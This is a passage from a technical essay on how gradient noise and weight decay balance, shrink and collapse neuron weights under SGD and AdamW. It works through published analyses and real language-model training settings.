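Fitting the data can be much faster than balancing the weights. If the target for uw is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the error in uw shrinks by a fraction of about 2η per step near the balanced solution. At a learning rate η of 0.1, the error falls by a factor of 2.7 about every 5 steps. Balancing by noise alone took 10,000 steps in the example above, 2,000 times as long.

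Ziyin and colleagues call this the slow-equilibrium phase, in which the model first reaches a minimum of the loss and then drifts along the set of minima toward the noise equilibrium. In the fast-equilibrium phase, noise is so strong that the weights stay close to equilibrium from early in training. The two-weight model would need a mean squared slope of about 20 instead of 0.01 to balance as fast as it fits. Large networks learn some features only after thousands of steps, so balancing can more easily match the speed at which they learn those features.

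Their paper mistakenly gives the time to reach equilibrium as proportional to the noise level η/(2B). In the paper's own equation, the speed of the drift is proportional to the noise level, so the time is inversely proportional to it. The paper's description of the two phases also has more noise leading to faster balancing.

In the slow regime, almost all balancing takes place after the model has fitted the data, so it depends on noise that persists. Hofmann's formulas show that little balancing happens without noise or weight decay. When the two-weight model starts with a product of 2 and an imbalance of 1, and trains towards a target of 1 at a learning rate of 0.1, the finite steps remove less than 2 per cent of the imbalance before the error vanishes.

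Ziyin and colleagues argue that a perfect fit is irrelevant for large language models, since the available text far exceeds what the models can memorise. This is a good reason to expect noise to persist in their training, but it doesn't show how large the noise is after averaging over the very large batches used to train them.

Slow balancing can still have practical effects. In a small matrix factorisation problem, SGD diverged when it started at a learning rate of 0.008. It remained stable when the first 5,000 steps used a rate of 0.001, because noise moved the weights to a flatter point during those steps. Ziyin and colleagues suggest this as one reason why warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, helps large models.

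### Entropic forces

The drift toward noise equilibria can also be written as the slope of an extra term in the loss. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues show that, to leading order in the learning rate, SGD behaves on average like gradient flow on

loss + weight-decay penalty + (η/4) × E‖mini-batch gradient‖².

They call the last term an effective entropy and its pull on the weights an entropic force. The name comes from thermodynamics, where such forces arise from random motion rather than a difference in energy. The effective entropy penalises large gradients, whether they come from the data as a whole or from mini-batch noise.

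In the two-weight model, the squared gradient is g²(u² + w²), so the extra term is (η/4)E[g²](u² + w²). The weight-decay penalty is (λ/2)(u² + w²), so for balancing, the noise acts like a weight decay of ηE[g²]/2. In the earlier example this is 0.0005, the same as the actual weight decay, which is why the two balanced the weights at the same speed.

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* connects the extra squared-gradient term to the irreversibility of training. If one gradient step forward is followed by one step backward from the new position, the weights do not return exactly to where they started, because the gradient has changed in between. Ziyin and colleagues show that, to leading order, the gap is proportional to the gradient of the squared-gradient term.

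Two experiments are evidence that the force also acts in networks closer to those used in practice. When the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 during the training of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the gradients grew, as expected if the high learning rate had been keeping them small. Similarly, in a two-layer transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, after 1,000 steps with Adam, a relative of AdamW, raising the learning rate fivefold reduced the fluctuation of the updates, whereas a higher rate increased it in a simple linear model.

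These experiments measured the size of gradients or updates, not the balance between layers. They make it plausible that entropic forces act in such networks but give no estimate of how quickly those forces would remove an imbalance. The formula is also only a leading-order approximation. In one run in *Neural Thermodynamics*, the squared-gradient term began to rise late in training as the loss became sharper, which the leading-order theory cannot explain.

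### Conservation over a finite run

Finite steps and noise break the conservation laws, but the laws can still hold approximately, which is enough for most uses of them. Ziyin and colleagues conclude in *Neural Thermodynamics* that results based on the laws "can only hold in the toy setting of an infinitesimal learning rate", but this is true only of results that require exact conservation.

Under the one-step rule, with the same slopes and weight decay as before but a learning rate of 0.001, noise removes about 0.1 per cent of the imbalance over 100,000 steps and decay removes about 10 per cent. At a learning rate of 0.1, practically none of the imbalance is left after the same number of steps. The law is therefore a good approximation at 0.001, even though that learning rate is not infinitesimal, but useless at 0.1.

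Fitting a given dataset takes a roughly fixed amount of training time ηN, where N is the number of steps. Over that time, noise removes a fraction of about η × (ηN) × E[g²] of the imbalance, so halving the learning rate halves the loss. This agrees with the error bound that Marcotte and colleagues proved for SGD. Weight decay removes a fraction of about 2λ × (ηN), which does not depend on the learning rate when ηN is fixed. A small learning rate therefore limits how much noise breaks the conservation law, but not how much weight decay does. Weight decay is easier to handle in theory, however, because it multiplies the imbalance by a known factor.

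Conserved quantities also stayed nearly constant in larger experiments. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, tracked them in SwiGLU and attention layers under mini-batch SGD on ImageNet-1K, a large image dataset, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The conservation errors grew with the learning rate. Tran and colleagues also proved that multi-head attention has no conserved quantities beyond the known matrices for each head, which settles the question Marcotte and colleagues had left open.

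A broken conservation law can still be useful when the drift is large, if the drift is known. Kunin and colleagues' equations, which include weight decay and finite steps, describe 12,751 separate combinations of weights in a version of VGG-16.

The disagreement is partly about whether to take the limit of long training or the limit of weak noise first. The proof by Ziyin and colleagues that noise of any strength balances the weights assumes unlimited training time. Over a run of fixed length, the effect of noise shrinks to zero as the noise gets weaker.

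*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for such a finite run. Both layers of a ReLU network learn a linear function through SGD on one example at a time, without weight decay. The weights start very small, and the two layers need not be balanced. Every neuron turns toward one of two directions, and the network then fits the function to any desired accuracy. How much each neuron contributes depends on its initial weights, and these shares stay nearly fixed as the weights grow.

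SGD therefore does not always remove the effect of initialization by the time it has learned a task. The setting favours this outcome because the labels contain no noise and the learning rate must shrink roughly with the cube of the desired error. Each step changes each neuron's imbalance by an amount of order η², so the changes are too small to matter before training ends.

The neurons in this theorem still finish almost balanced, because training conserves the small imbalance they start with. Suppose a pair of weights starts at u = 0.02 and w = 0.01. One squared weight is four times the other, but the imbalance, which is the difference between them, is only 0.0003. If training keeps that difference fixed while the product uw grows to 1, the two squared weights end up within 0.03 per cent of each other. Growth from a small start can therefore balance layers without gradient noise or weight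 decay, so nearly equal norms in a trained network don't show which of the three caused them.

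## How far balancing gets in large training runs with AdamW

The speeds worked out for SGD don't carry over directly to large language models, because nearly all of these are trained with AdamW. The effect of weight decay is still easy to calculate, because its strength at each step depends only on the learning rate η and the decay setting λ, which many developers publish. Adding up ηλ over a run gives the number of decay timescales the run covers, which is less than one for short research runs and dozens for the longest runs. It is harder to work out where the weights settle, because AdamW changes both the pull toward balance and the effect of gradient noise.

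### Weights as a moving average

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. One step changes a weight θ to

θ′ = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηa, with a = m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The normalised gradient a puts all weights on a common scale. A weight with typical gradients of 0.1 and a weight with typical gradients of 0.001 take steps of about the same size. Decay acts outside the division and shrinks both weights by the same fraction.

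Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, build on a simple rearrangement of this update:

θ′ = (1 − ηλ) × θ + ηλ × (−a/λ).

Each AdamW step sets the new weight to a weighted average of the old weight and the latest update, −a/λ, where a is Adam's normalized gradient and λ is the weight decay. With learning rate η, every later step multiplies that update's share by 1 − ηλ, so the weights average updates over roughly the decay timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. This is about 33,000 steps at η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1.

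The contribution of the initial weights shrinks in the same way. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to learning rates that change during training. If T is the sum of ηλ over all steps, the final weights include the initial weights scaled by about e^(−T).

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested whether models retain their training data on this timescale. After training, they measured each language model's loss on every training batch again, in the original order. The models had 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The loss dipped for batches from a particular part of the run, and the dip moved when the timescale changed. The loss curves had nearly the same shape whenever the timescale was the same fraction of the run, whichever of learning rate, weight decay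 or batch size they changed. Early batches had less lasting effect than the moving average alone would predict.

The moving average treats the updates as given, although each update depends on the weights at the time, a formal limitation that Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge in *Straight to Zero*. The final weights can therefore still depend on the initial weights after training has erased the initial weights' direct contribution to the average.

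Developers also don't apply weight decay to every parameter. They commonly exempt the learned gains of the normalisation layers, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) did in its Llama-style experiments. Decay then cannot balance query gains against key gains.

### Three terms in the imbalance

Under SGD, the imbalance between two weight vectors u and w linked by a rescaling symmetry follows an exact rule because u·g_u equals w·g_w on every batch. AdamW replaces the gradients with normalised gradients a_u and a_w, which gives

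new imbalance = (1 − ηλ)² × old imbalance − 2η(1 − ηλ)(u·a_u − w·a_w) + η²(‖a_u‖² − ‖a_w‖²).

The middle term no longer cancels, because AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by a different number. This term can push the imbalance in either direction, as Morrow observed.

A small bias in the gradients is enough for this term to cancel the effect of decay. Suppose u has 4,096 entries of size 0.02 and w has 4,096 of size 0.01, so the imbalance is about 1.2. At λ = 0.1, decay does not reduce this imbalance if the normalised gradients push each entry of u away from zero by an average of 0.0015 and have no net effect on w. Individual normalised gradients can be hundreds of times larger than 0.0015.

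In the two-weight model, the gradients with respect to u and w are gw and gu. If both weights are positive and change slowly, dividing each gradient by √v, its typical size, removes the factors w and u. Both weights then receive the same update, so u − w stays constant instead of u² − w².

Suppose u starts at 0.3 and w at 0.1, and the target product uw is 1. Gradient flow would keep the imbalance u² − w² at 0.08. AdamW without decay keeps the gap u − w at 0.2, so fitting the data takes the weights to about 1.10 and 0.90 and increases the imbalance fivefold, to 0.40. The ratio of the squared weights still falls from 9 to 1.5.

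Gradient noise also no longer balances the weights in this model. Each noisy gradient step moves both weights by the same amount, so noise of any size leaves the gap between them unchanged. Only weight decay shrinks the gap, by a fraction ηλ per step. If the data hold the product of the weights at 1, the imbalance shrinks at about the same rate, which is half the rate under SGD.

### Timescales covered by real runs

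The number of timescales a run covers is λ times the average learning rate times the number of steps. Many language models are trained with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If the schedule ends at a tenth of the peak, the average is 0.55 times the peak.

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's models, gives 2 trillion training tokens in batches of 4 million, which makes 500,000 steps, with λ = 0.1 and a cosine schedule of this kind. At a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for the model with 7 billion parameters, the sum is

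0.1 × 0.55 × 0.0003 × 500,000 ≈ 8.2.

Research runs are often much shorter. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues trained Llama-2-style and OLMo-2 models on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. They also studied OLMo-2-1B at 140 tokens per parameter. For that longer run at the default weight decay, they used a model from Bordt and Pawelczyk's *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). Its learning rate stayed nearly constant after warmup, then fell to zero over the last 10,000 of 100,000 steps. The older OLMo-1B had a schedule of 2 trillion tokens, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026).

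All the runs below use λ = 0.1. The last column gives e^(−T), the share of the initial weights that remains.

| Run | Steps | Peak η | Timescales covered | Initial weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-style 1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 19,000 | 0.0002 | 0.21 | 81% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 14,000 | 0.0004 | 0.31 | 73% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 140 tokens per parameter | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 3.6 | 3% |
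| Llama 2 7B | 500,000 | 0.0003 | 8.2 | 0.03% |
| OLMo-1B | 477,000 | 0.0004 | 10.5 | 0.003% |
| OLMo-2-1B, fully trained | 1.9 million | 0.0004 | about 42 | none |

The last row is an estimate that assumes a run of 4 trillion tokens, the same batch size as the shorter OLMo-2 runs, and a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate. Ending at zero would give 38 timescales, and stopping the schedule four fifths of the way through would give 50.

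In the two shortest runs, decay alone leaves about half of the initial imbalance if the imbalance shrinks at the SGD rate, and about four fifths if it shrinks at the slower rate of the two-weight model. In the Llama 2 and fully trained OLMo runs, almost none remains at either rate. Two models with the same architecture, optimizer and decay setting can therefore differ greatly in how long decay had to act. Stronger decay can compensate for a short run. At λ = 1, OLMo-2-1B covers about 3 timescales in its 14,000 steps.

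These numbers come from the training settings, not from measured weights. They show the share of the original imbalance that weight decay would remove, but AdamW's other two terms can create new imbalance throughout training.

### The timescale that gives the lowest loss

Developers choose weight decay to lower the loss, not to balance layers. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured which setting works best across hundreds of training runs. They expressed the timescale at the peak learning rate as a fraction of the run, and found that the best fraction depends on the number of training tokens per parameter:

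best fraction ∝ (tokens per parameter)^(−0.5).

The fraction is about 1 at one token per parameter, so the law gives about 0.22 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.08 at 140. The learning rate averages half its peak over the schedule, so the best runs cover about 2 timescales at 20 tokens per parameter and 6 at 140. The law fit the data closely and also predicted the best setting for a run with 1,000 times as much computation as one of the small runs used to fit it. The best fraction stayed the same up to a certain batch size, so the best λ rose in proportion to batch size over that range.

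Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this. At 20 tokens per parameter, the lowest validation loss came at λ = 0.5 for the Llama-style 1B model and at λ = 0.6 for OLMo-2-1B. Those runs cover about 1.0 and 1.9 timescales, compared with 0.21 and 0.31 at the default λ = 0.1. At 140 tokens per parameter, the default gave a lower loss than either 0.3 or 1.0. Llama 2 7B, trained on 286 tokens per parameter, ran for 15 timescales at the peak learning rate, which is also close to the 17 expected from the law, although the design and schedule differ.

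Tuning hyperparameters for low loss thus tends to give weight decay enough time to erase the initial imbalance. Under this law, training the same model on a hundred times as much data makes the run last ten times as many decay timescales.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a possible exception in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 22 to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and kept λ at 0.1 while searching for the best learning rate. Longer runs favoured smaller learning rates, but the best rate for large runs was higher than a straight-line extrapolation from small ones predicted.

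Their explanation depends on how long a weight matrix's norm takes to stabilise. The squared norm approaches its final value over 1/(2ηλ) steps, half the weight-decay timescale. That is about 5,000 steps at η = 0.001 but 327,680 steps at η = 0.000015, more than the 200,000 steps of their longest runs. If the learning rate is small enough, training ends while the norms are still changing, which they call the pre-equilibrium regime. Yang and colleagues argue that longer runs can end in this regime because they favour smaller learning rates.

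The mechanism is sound, but longer runs would cover fewer timescales only if the learning rate fell faster than the number of steps rose. If λ, model size and batch size stay fixed, the best learning rate under the *Power Lines* law falls only as the inverse square root of the amount of data, so the number of timescales still grows. A larger model trained on the same data is more likely to cover fewer timescales, because it has fewer tokens per parameter and the law's optimal number of timescales is then lower.

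Yang and colleagues' best evidence that norms matter comes from AdamH, an optimizer that fixes the norms of both the weights and the updates. With AdamH, the weight norm does not drift slowly toward a stable value, and the best step size followed an almost perfect power law in the amount of data.

### The noise floor

Even after dozens of timescales, weight decay does not drive the weights to zero. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate where a weight settles if its gradients are pure noise. Suppose the normalised gradient has mean zero and mean square one, and is independent of the weight. One step then gives

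new mean square = (1 − ηλ)² × old mean square + η².

At each step, decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ of a weight's mean square, and noise adds η². The two cancel when the mean square is η/(2λ), so the weight's typical size is √(η/(2λ)). At η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.04. Momentum doesn't change this size, because it spreads each gradient's contribution over several steps without changing the total.

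A floor of 0.04 is twice the typical initial weight of 0.02 in the GPT-2-style models that Yang and colleagues trained, so noise and decay together would make such weights grow. The floor falls with the learning rate, but the weights adjust slowly. At a tenth of the peak rate, the floor is 0.012, and the mean square of the weights needs about 167,000 steps to get most of the way to the corresponding value. Applying the formula over Llama 2 7B's learning-rate schedule gives a typical weight of about 0.018 at the end of training.

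Larger batches weaken the noise under SGD, but under AdamW the floor does not depend on batch size as long as noise dominates the gradients, because AdamW normalizes the gradients by their size.

The formula assumes that ε is negligible, which may not be true for Llama 2. Its report gives ε = 0.00001 and a cap of 1 on the norm of the whole gradient. If a gradient of norm 1 were spread evenly over 7 billion parameters, each entry would have a size of about 0.000012. Adding ε to √v would then nearly double the divisor and lower the floor by almost half. Real gradients are uneven, so the effect would be much larger for some weights than for others.

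Noise also equalizes norms without symmetry. If every entry of a vector settles at the same typical size, the vector's squared norm is its number of entries times η/(2λ), so vectors with the same number of entries end up with nearly the same norm. With 4,096 independent entries, the squared norm varies randomly by only about 2 per cent.

In a SwiGLU unit, the norm of the gate vector g can help tell the two explanations apart. Symmetry links only the linear vector u and the output vector d, whereas noise under AdamW also drives g toward the same norm. If all three norms are equal, the match between u and d is therefore only weak evidence of balancing by symmetry.

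The two explanations predict different norms when query heads share a key matrix. In a balanced group of eight query heads, the squared norms of the query matrices add up to the squared norm of the shared key matrix. Under AdamW, noise instead gives each query matrix the same norm as the key matrix, so their squared norms add up to eight times the key matrix's squared norm.

### How much signal a weight needs

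The gradient of a useful weight contains signal as well as noise. If the normalised gradient averages ā, signal and decay cancel when the weight's size is |ā|/λ. At λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.02 therefore does not shrink on average if its normalised gradient averages at least 0.002 in the direction that enlarges it. If the normalised gradient were always +1 or −1, a split of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent between the two signs would be enough. At λ = 1, the required average is ten times larger.

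A signal this faint is hard to see in a single weight, because the noise is twice as large. But a neuron combines thousands of weights. If 4,096 of them each carry a signal of 0.02, the signal forms a vector of length 1.28, while the noise along that direction has a typical size of 0.04. The neuron can therefore detect its pattern reliably.

AdamW also makes it harder for decay to drive a pair of weights to zero. Under SGD, the data gradients on both weights in the two-weight model shrink as the weights do, so strong enough decay takes them to zero. AdamW divides out this shrinkage, so a consistent signal produces the same normalised gradient however small the weights become, and they settle at a size proportional to the signal. Decay can take them to zero only when the gradients are small enough for ε to matter.

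The threshold for surviving decay is therefore very low for weights, or directions in weight space, that the data consistently support. Decay at the default strength mainly removes those whose gradients have almost no consistent sign, and gradient noise then brings them back up to the noise floor. In a matrix, this noise adds a random component in every direction, which works against an exactly low rank.

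### Decay as a way to control step size

Weight decay may be useful for reasons that have little to do with simplicity. It keeps weight vectors short, so each training step changes their direction more. For some weights, such as those that produce normalised queries, only the direction affects the network's output.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi call the resulting steady state rotational equilibrium. Each vector's norm stops changing on average, and its direction turns by

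√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians per step,

where β₁ sets how slowly the average of past gradients changes. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, this is about 0.1 degrees. The formula contains no property of the layer, so all neurons turn at the same average rate. Their paper describes this as balanced learning, but it means equal rotation, not zero imbalance. Two linked vectors can turn at the same rate and still have very different norms.

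Kosson and colleagues also built optimizers that directly set how much the weights rotate at each step. These optimizers kept the benefits of weight decay and needed much less warmup, so the benefits do not require a penalty on large weights.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. They trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps and found a lower final training loss with weight decay at λ = 0.1 and 0.3 than without it. When they then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate so that its ratio to the weight norm followed that of the runs with decay, the loss curves matched throughout training.

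A single learning-rate schedule for the whole network cannot reproduce the way weight decay shrinks each neuron's imbalance. Decay had time to act, since the runs covered about 1.6 timescales at λ = 0.1 and 5 at λ = 0.3. If the loss curves still matched, any extra balancing made little difference to the loss, though it may have changed the weights in ways the loss curves don't show.

The substitute schedule worked only at full numerical precision. The models without decay diverged in bfloat16, a less precise number format common in large-scale training. In a separate test with longer texts and a higher learning rate, all three bfloat16 runs without decay also diverged, while the runs with decay stayed stable. This gives developers a practical reason to keep weight decay even if they don't want simpler models.

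Image classifiers trained for many passes are different because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with SGD and found the lowest test error when ηλ was about 0.005, which gives a decay timescale of only about 200 steps. At a high learning rate, decay stopped the weights from growing, which kept the training loss from falling to zero and allowed gradient noise to persist. In such a network, decay can help balance layers both by shrinking the imbalance directly and by maintaining the gradient noise that would otherwise disappear once the model fits its data.

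D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning a penalty that improves results on new data by restricting the model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this for a single pass through the data but not for repeated passes. It compares ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. All had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 96 billion tokens. With 96 billion tokens of unique data, neither kind benefited from weight decay, and both learned faster without it. When the models instead saw 1 billion tokens 96 times, removing decay worsened validation loss severely for the ordinary model and much less for the diffusion model.

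The single-pass result conflicts with the small gain that D'Angelo and colleagues found for GPT-2 and with Han and colleagues' preference for stronger decay at 20 tokens per parameter. The effect of decay on the loss evidently depends on the learning rate, the schedule and the length of the run, as expected if decay mainly controls step size.

Some of Han and colleagues' measurements are harder to explain through the training loss alone. As they raised λ in OLMo-2-1B, the gap between the model's training loss and its loss on new text shrank steadily, even after a single pass over the data. Models with stronger decay also did better after fine-tuning, in some cases despite a higher loss beforehand. At 140 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Strong decay therefore changes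 more than the speed of learning. The same models had lower-rank attention matrices, but Han and colleagues note that this correlation does not show that the lower rank caused the improvement.

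## When neurons vanish or become identical

Long training runs give weight decay time to balance layers, but collapse takes a stronger push. Noise or decay has to bring a neuron's weights close to zero or to another neuron's weights, and keep them there even if moving away would lower the loss. Weight decay could plausibly do this. The noise in SGD can do it too, which Chen and colleagues call stochastic collapse, even though random steps seem more likely to move the weights away.

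### How random steps can shrink a weight

Near an invariant set, the part of the gradient that points toward or away from the set is roughly proportional to the distance from it. Each SGD step therefore multiplies that distance by a random factor.

Suppose each step multiplies the distance by either 1.6 or 0.5, with equal odds. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean distance over many runs grows by 5 per cent per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. After 100 steps, the mean distance is about 130 times larger, while the distance in a typical run is about 70,000 times smaller. A few runs with long streaks of growth account for the whole increase in the mean.

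The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion, which is also a standard model of share prices:

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB.

Here θ is the distance from the set, μ is the outward drift, ζ is the strength of the noise and dB is a random increment with mean zero. The logarithm of the distance then follows

d(log θ) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dB.

The distance shrinks to zero in the long run if half the noise variance, ζ²/2, exceeds the outward drift, μ.

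Chen and colleagues prove a matching condition for a continuous approximation of SGD in one dimension. The set attracts the weights if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

L″(0) is the curvature of the full-data loss across the set, which is negative when moving away lowers the loss. D is the variance of the gradient between examples, multiplied by η/(2B). If the curvature itself has variance σ² between examples, the condition becomes

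−(mean curvature) < ησ²/(2B).

A high learning rate and a small batch therefore favour collapse, even onto a local maximum of the loss. Chen and colleagues show this with the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which has minima at about ±1.22 and a local maximum at zero. The predicted threshold for collapse is ζ = √3 (about 1.73). In their simulations, when ζ was 0.1 the weight stayed near the minima, and when ζ was 2.5 it went to zero.

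A neuron in a real network has thousands of weights, which makes collapse by noise harder. Noise at right angles to the current displacement increases the distance from the set, by the Pythagorean theorem. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives the condition for trapping the weights when noise is equally strong in k directions. Noise alone can meet this condition only if k is 1. With more directions, the average gradient or weight decay has to provide the inward pull. Mini-batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so it can still cause collapse, but less easily than one-dimensional examples suggest.

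### Signal against noise in a single neuron

For the smallest network with an activation function, f(x) = w₂σ(w₁x), Chen and colleagues express the condition in terms of the data. They add random noise with standard deviation ζ to the labels and assume a smooth activation function that is zero at zero. The point where both weights are zero attracts them if

σ′(0)ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx².

The right-hand side is the signal, the steepness of the line through the origin that best fits the data. For a tanh neuron, σ′(0) is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise level of 1, the neuron collapses if the steepness is less than 0.05. A line this shallow explains only about 0.25 per cent of the variation in the labels when the inputs have variance 1.

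This calculation assumes one noisy example per step. Averaging over B examples with independent noise divides the left-hand side by B, so with a batch of 128 the threshold falls to about 0.0004. Weight decay raises the threshold by λ if the inputs have a mean square of 1. At the common setting of λ = 0.0005, noise and decay would therefore have about equal effects in this example and would remove only neurons with almost no signal.

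The simulations agreed with the predicted threshold but tested only part of the claim. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, and a neuron counted as collapsed if its weights ended within 0.01 of zero, so nearly all the neurons started within the collapsed range. The simulations therefore show when small neurons fail to grow, but not whether noise can shrink a neuron that is already large.

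A similar condition holds for two-layer linear networks, if the layers start balanced and the weights and noise line up with the structure of the data. The network never learns a direction whose singular value in the data is below ηζ²/2. Noise lowers the other singular values by ηζ²/2 on average, the same amount as weight decay with λ = ηζ²/2.

This kind of collapse can reverse when the learning rate drops, because the threshold drops with it and some collapsed directions start to grow again. The directions closest to zero take longest to recover. In a network trained to copy a rank-8 matrix from noisy data, more gradient noise before the drop gave a lower test error afterwards, because weak directions that mostly contained noise had less time to recover.

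### The mirror-symmetry theorem

Weight decay can produce the same structures without noise. Ziyin considers any loss that stays the same when the weight vector is reflected in a mirror. Swapping two neurons is such a reflection, and its mirror contains all the weight settings in which the two neurons are identical. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's weights is another, and its mirror contains the settings in which those weights are zero.

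If a weight vector lies at distance s from the mirror, moving it straight onto the mirror lowers the weight-decay penalty by λs²/2. The point on the mirror has a lower total loss if

λ > 2 × (increase in data loss) / s².

For two neurons whose weight vectors are √2 apart, s is 1. If replacing both with their average raises the data loss by 0.001, the replacement lowers the total loss, including the weight decay penalty, only when λ is above 0.002, four times the common setting of 0.0005.

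The threshold can also be zero. For example, if the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², only the sum of the weights matters, and any positive weight decay makes the two weights equal. Therefore, when a trained network has identical neurons, making them identical may not have increased its loss.

The proof that enough weight decay puts every minimum on the mirror assumes that the curvature has a lower bound. It uses enough decay to make the total loss convex, with a single lowest point. If a network has a minimum where two neurons in a layer differ, swapping them gives a second minimum, so the loss can't have this convex shape. A network that can still settle into such a minimum therefore has less decay than the proof uses.

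A local version of the condition is easier to meet. Weight decay adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so full-batch gradient descent with small steps pulls nearby weights toward the mirror if the loss's lowest curvature across the mirror, before weight decay, is above −λ.

Ziyin found experimentally that ordinary weight decay can collapse weights with little signal. The experiment replaced every weight in a ResNet-18 with a product of two weights, which gives each one its own rescaling symmetry. With a decay of 0.0005, both this network and the ordinary one reached about 93 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The modified network was very sparse, and setting its weights below 0.000001 to zero had no visible effect on accuracy. Ordinary networks don't have a rescaling symmetry for each weight, so this result doesn't show how many of their neurons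 would vanish.

### A learning-rate threshold, and what batches do to it

Ziyin also gives a threshold for SGD that does not use the continuous approximation. If h is the curvature across the mirror on one batch, including any weight decay, one step multiplies the distance from the mirror by 1 − ηh. The distance goes to zero if and only if

average of log|1 − ηh| < 0.

Ziyin takes this exact condition from *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). The average is known as the Lyapunov exponent. When ηh is small, the condition becomes approximately

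η > −2 × (mean of h) / (mean of h²).

Suppose h has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 on single examples. The mean of h² is 0.1² + 1² = 1.01, so the threshold is 0.2/1.01, or about 0.2. If h is normally distributed, the exact exponent turns negative at a learning rate of about 0.19 and becomes positive again at about 1.4, because such large steps push the weights outward.

With a batch of 100, the mean of h stays at −0.1 but the standard deviation falls to 0.1. Collapse is then impossible, because the exact exponent is positive at every learning rate. A batch of about a dozen is already enough to rule it out. At a learning rate of 10, for example, the factor 1 − ηh has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The exponent is about +0.52, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.7 per step in a typical run. The mean of h² is now 0.02, so the approximate threshold rises to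 10, while Chen and colleagues' continuous condition gives 20. Neither value is right, because both approximations assume small steps.

Collapse can still occur with larger batches when the signal is weaker. If the mean curvature is −0.001 instead of −0.1, the learning-rate threshold with a batch of 100 is about 0.2 again. At a learning rate of 0.4, the distance would then shrink by a factor of 2.7 about every 2,500 steps, and a weight decay of 0.0005 would speed this up by about 50 per cent. In large-batch training, noise can collapse only neurons whose growth would barely lower the loss, and weight decay acts on the same neurons.

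### Clusters of neurons in VGG-16 and ResNet-18

Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence from full-sized image classifiers. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, for up to 1,000,000 steps. They used GELU instead of ReLU in both networks because ReLU's rescaling symmetry may create additional invariant sets.

A neuron counted as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights both had norms below 10 per cent of the largest in its layer. Two neurons counted as identical if the distance between their weight vectors was less than 10 per cent of their norms. The clustering procedure in the appendix instead limits a normalised squared distance to 0.1, so vectors of equal length can differ by up to about 32 per cent of their norm. Both limits are strict for vectors with thousands of entries, since unrelated vectors of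 equal length differ by about 141 per cent of their norm.

In several layers, many neurons formed large clusters with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights, while other layers showed little clustering. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, as one would expect if training removed spare capacity.

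These runs are long for such small datasets, which both have 50,000 training images. The appendix doesn't give the batch size for the main runs, but with a common batch size of 128, 100,000 steps would be about 256 passes through the data, and 1,000,000 steps would be about 2,560. Most large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

The networks also kept losing independent neurons after their performance stopped improving. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy levelled off by 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through the training data. Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Networks that trained longer at the higher rate had fewer independent neurons when it was lowered and reached higher accuracy afterward. This fits their explanation that collapse reduces overfitting, but a longer phase at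 a high learning rate changes the network in other ways too.

### Noise or weight decay?

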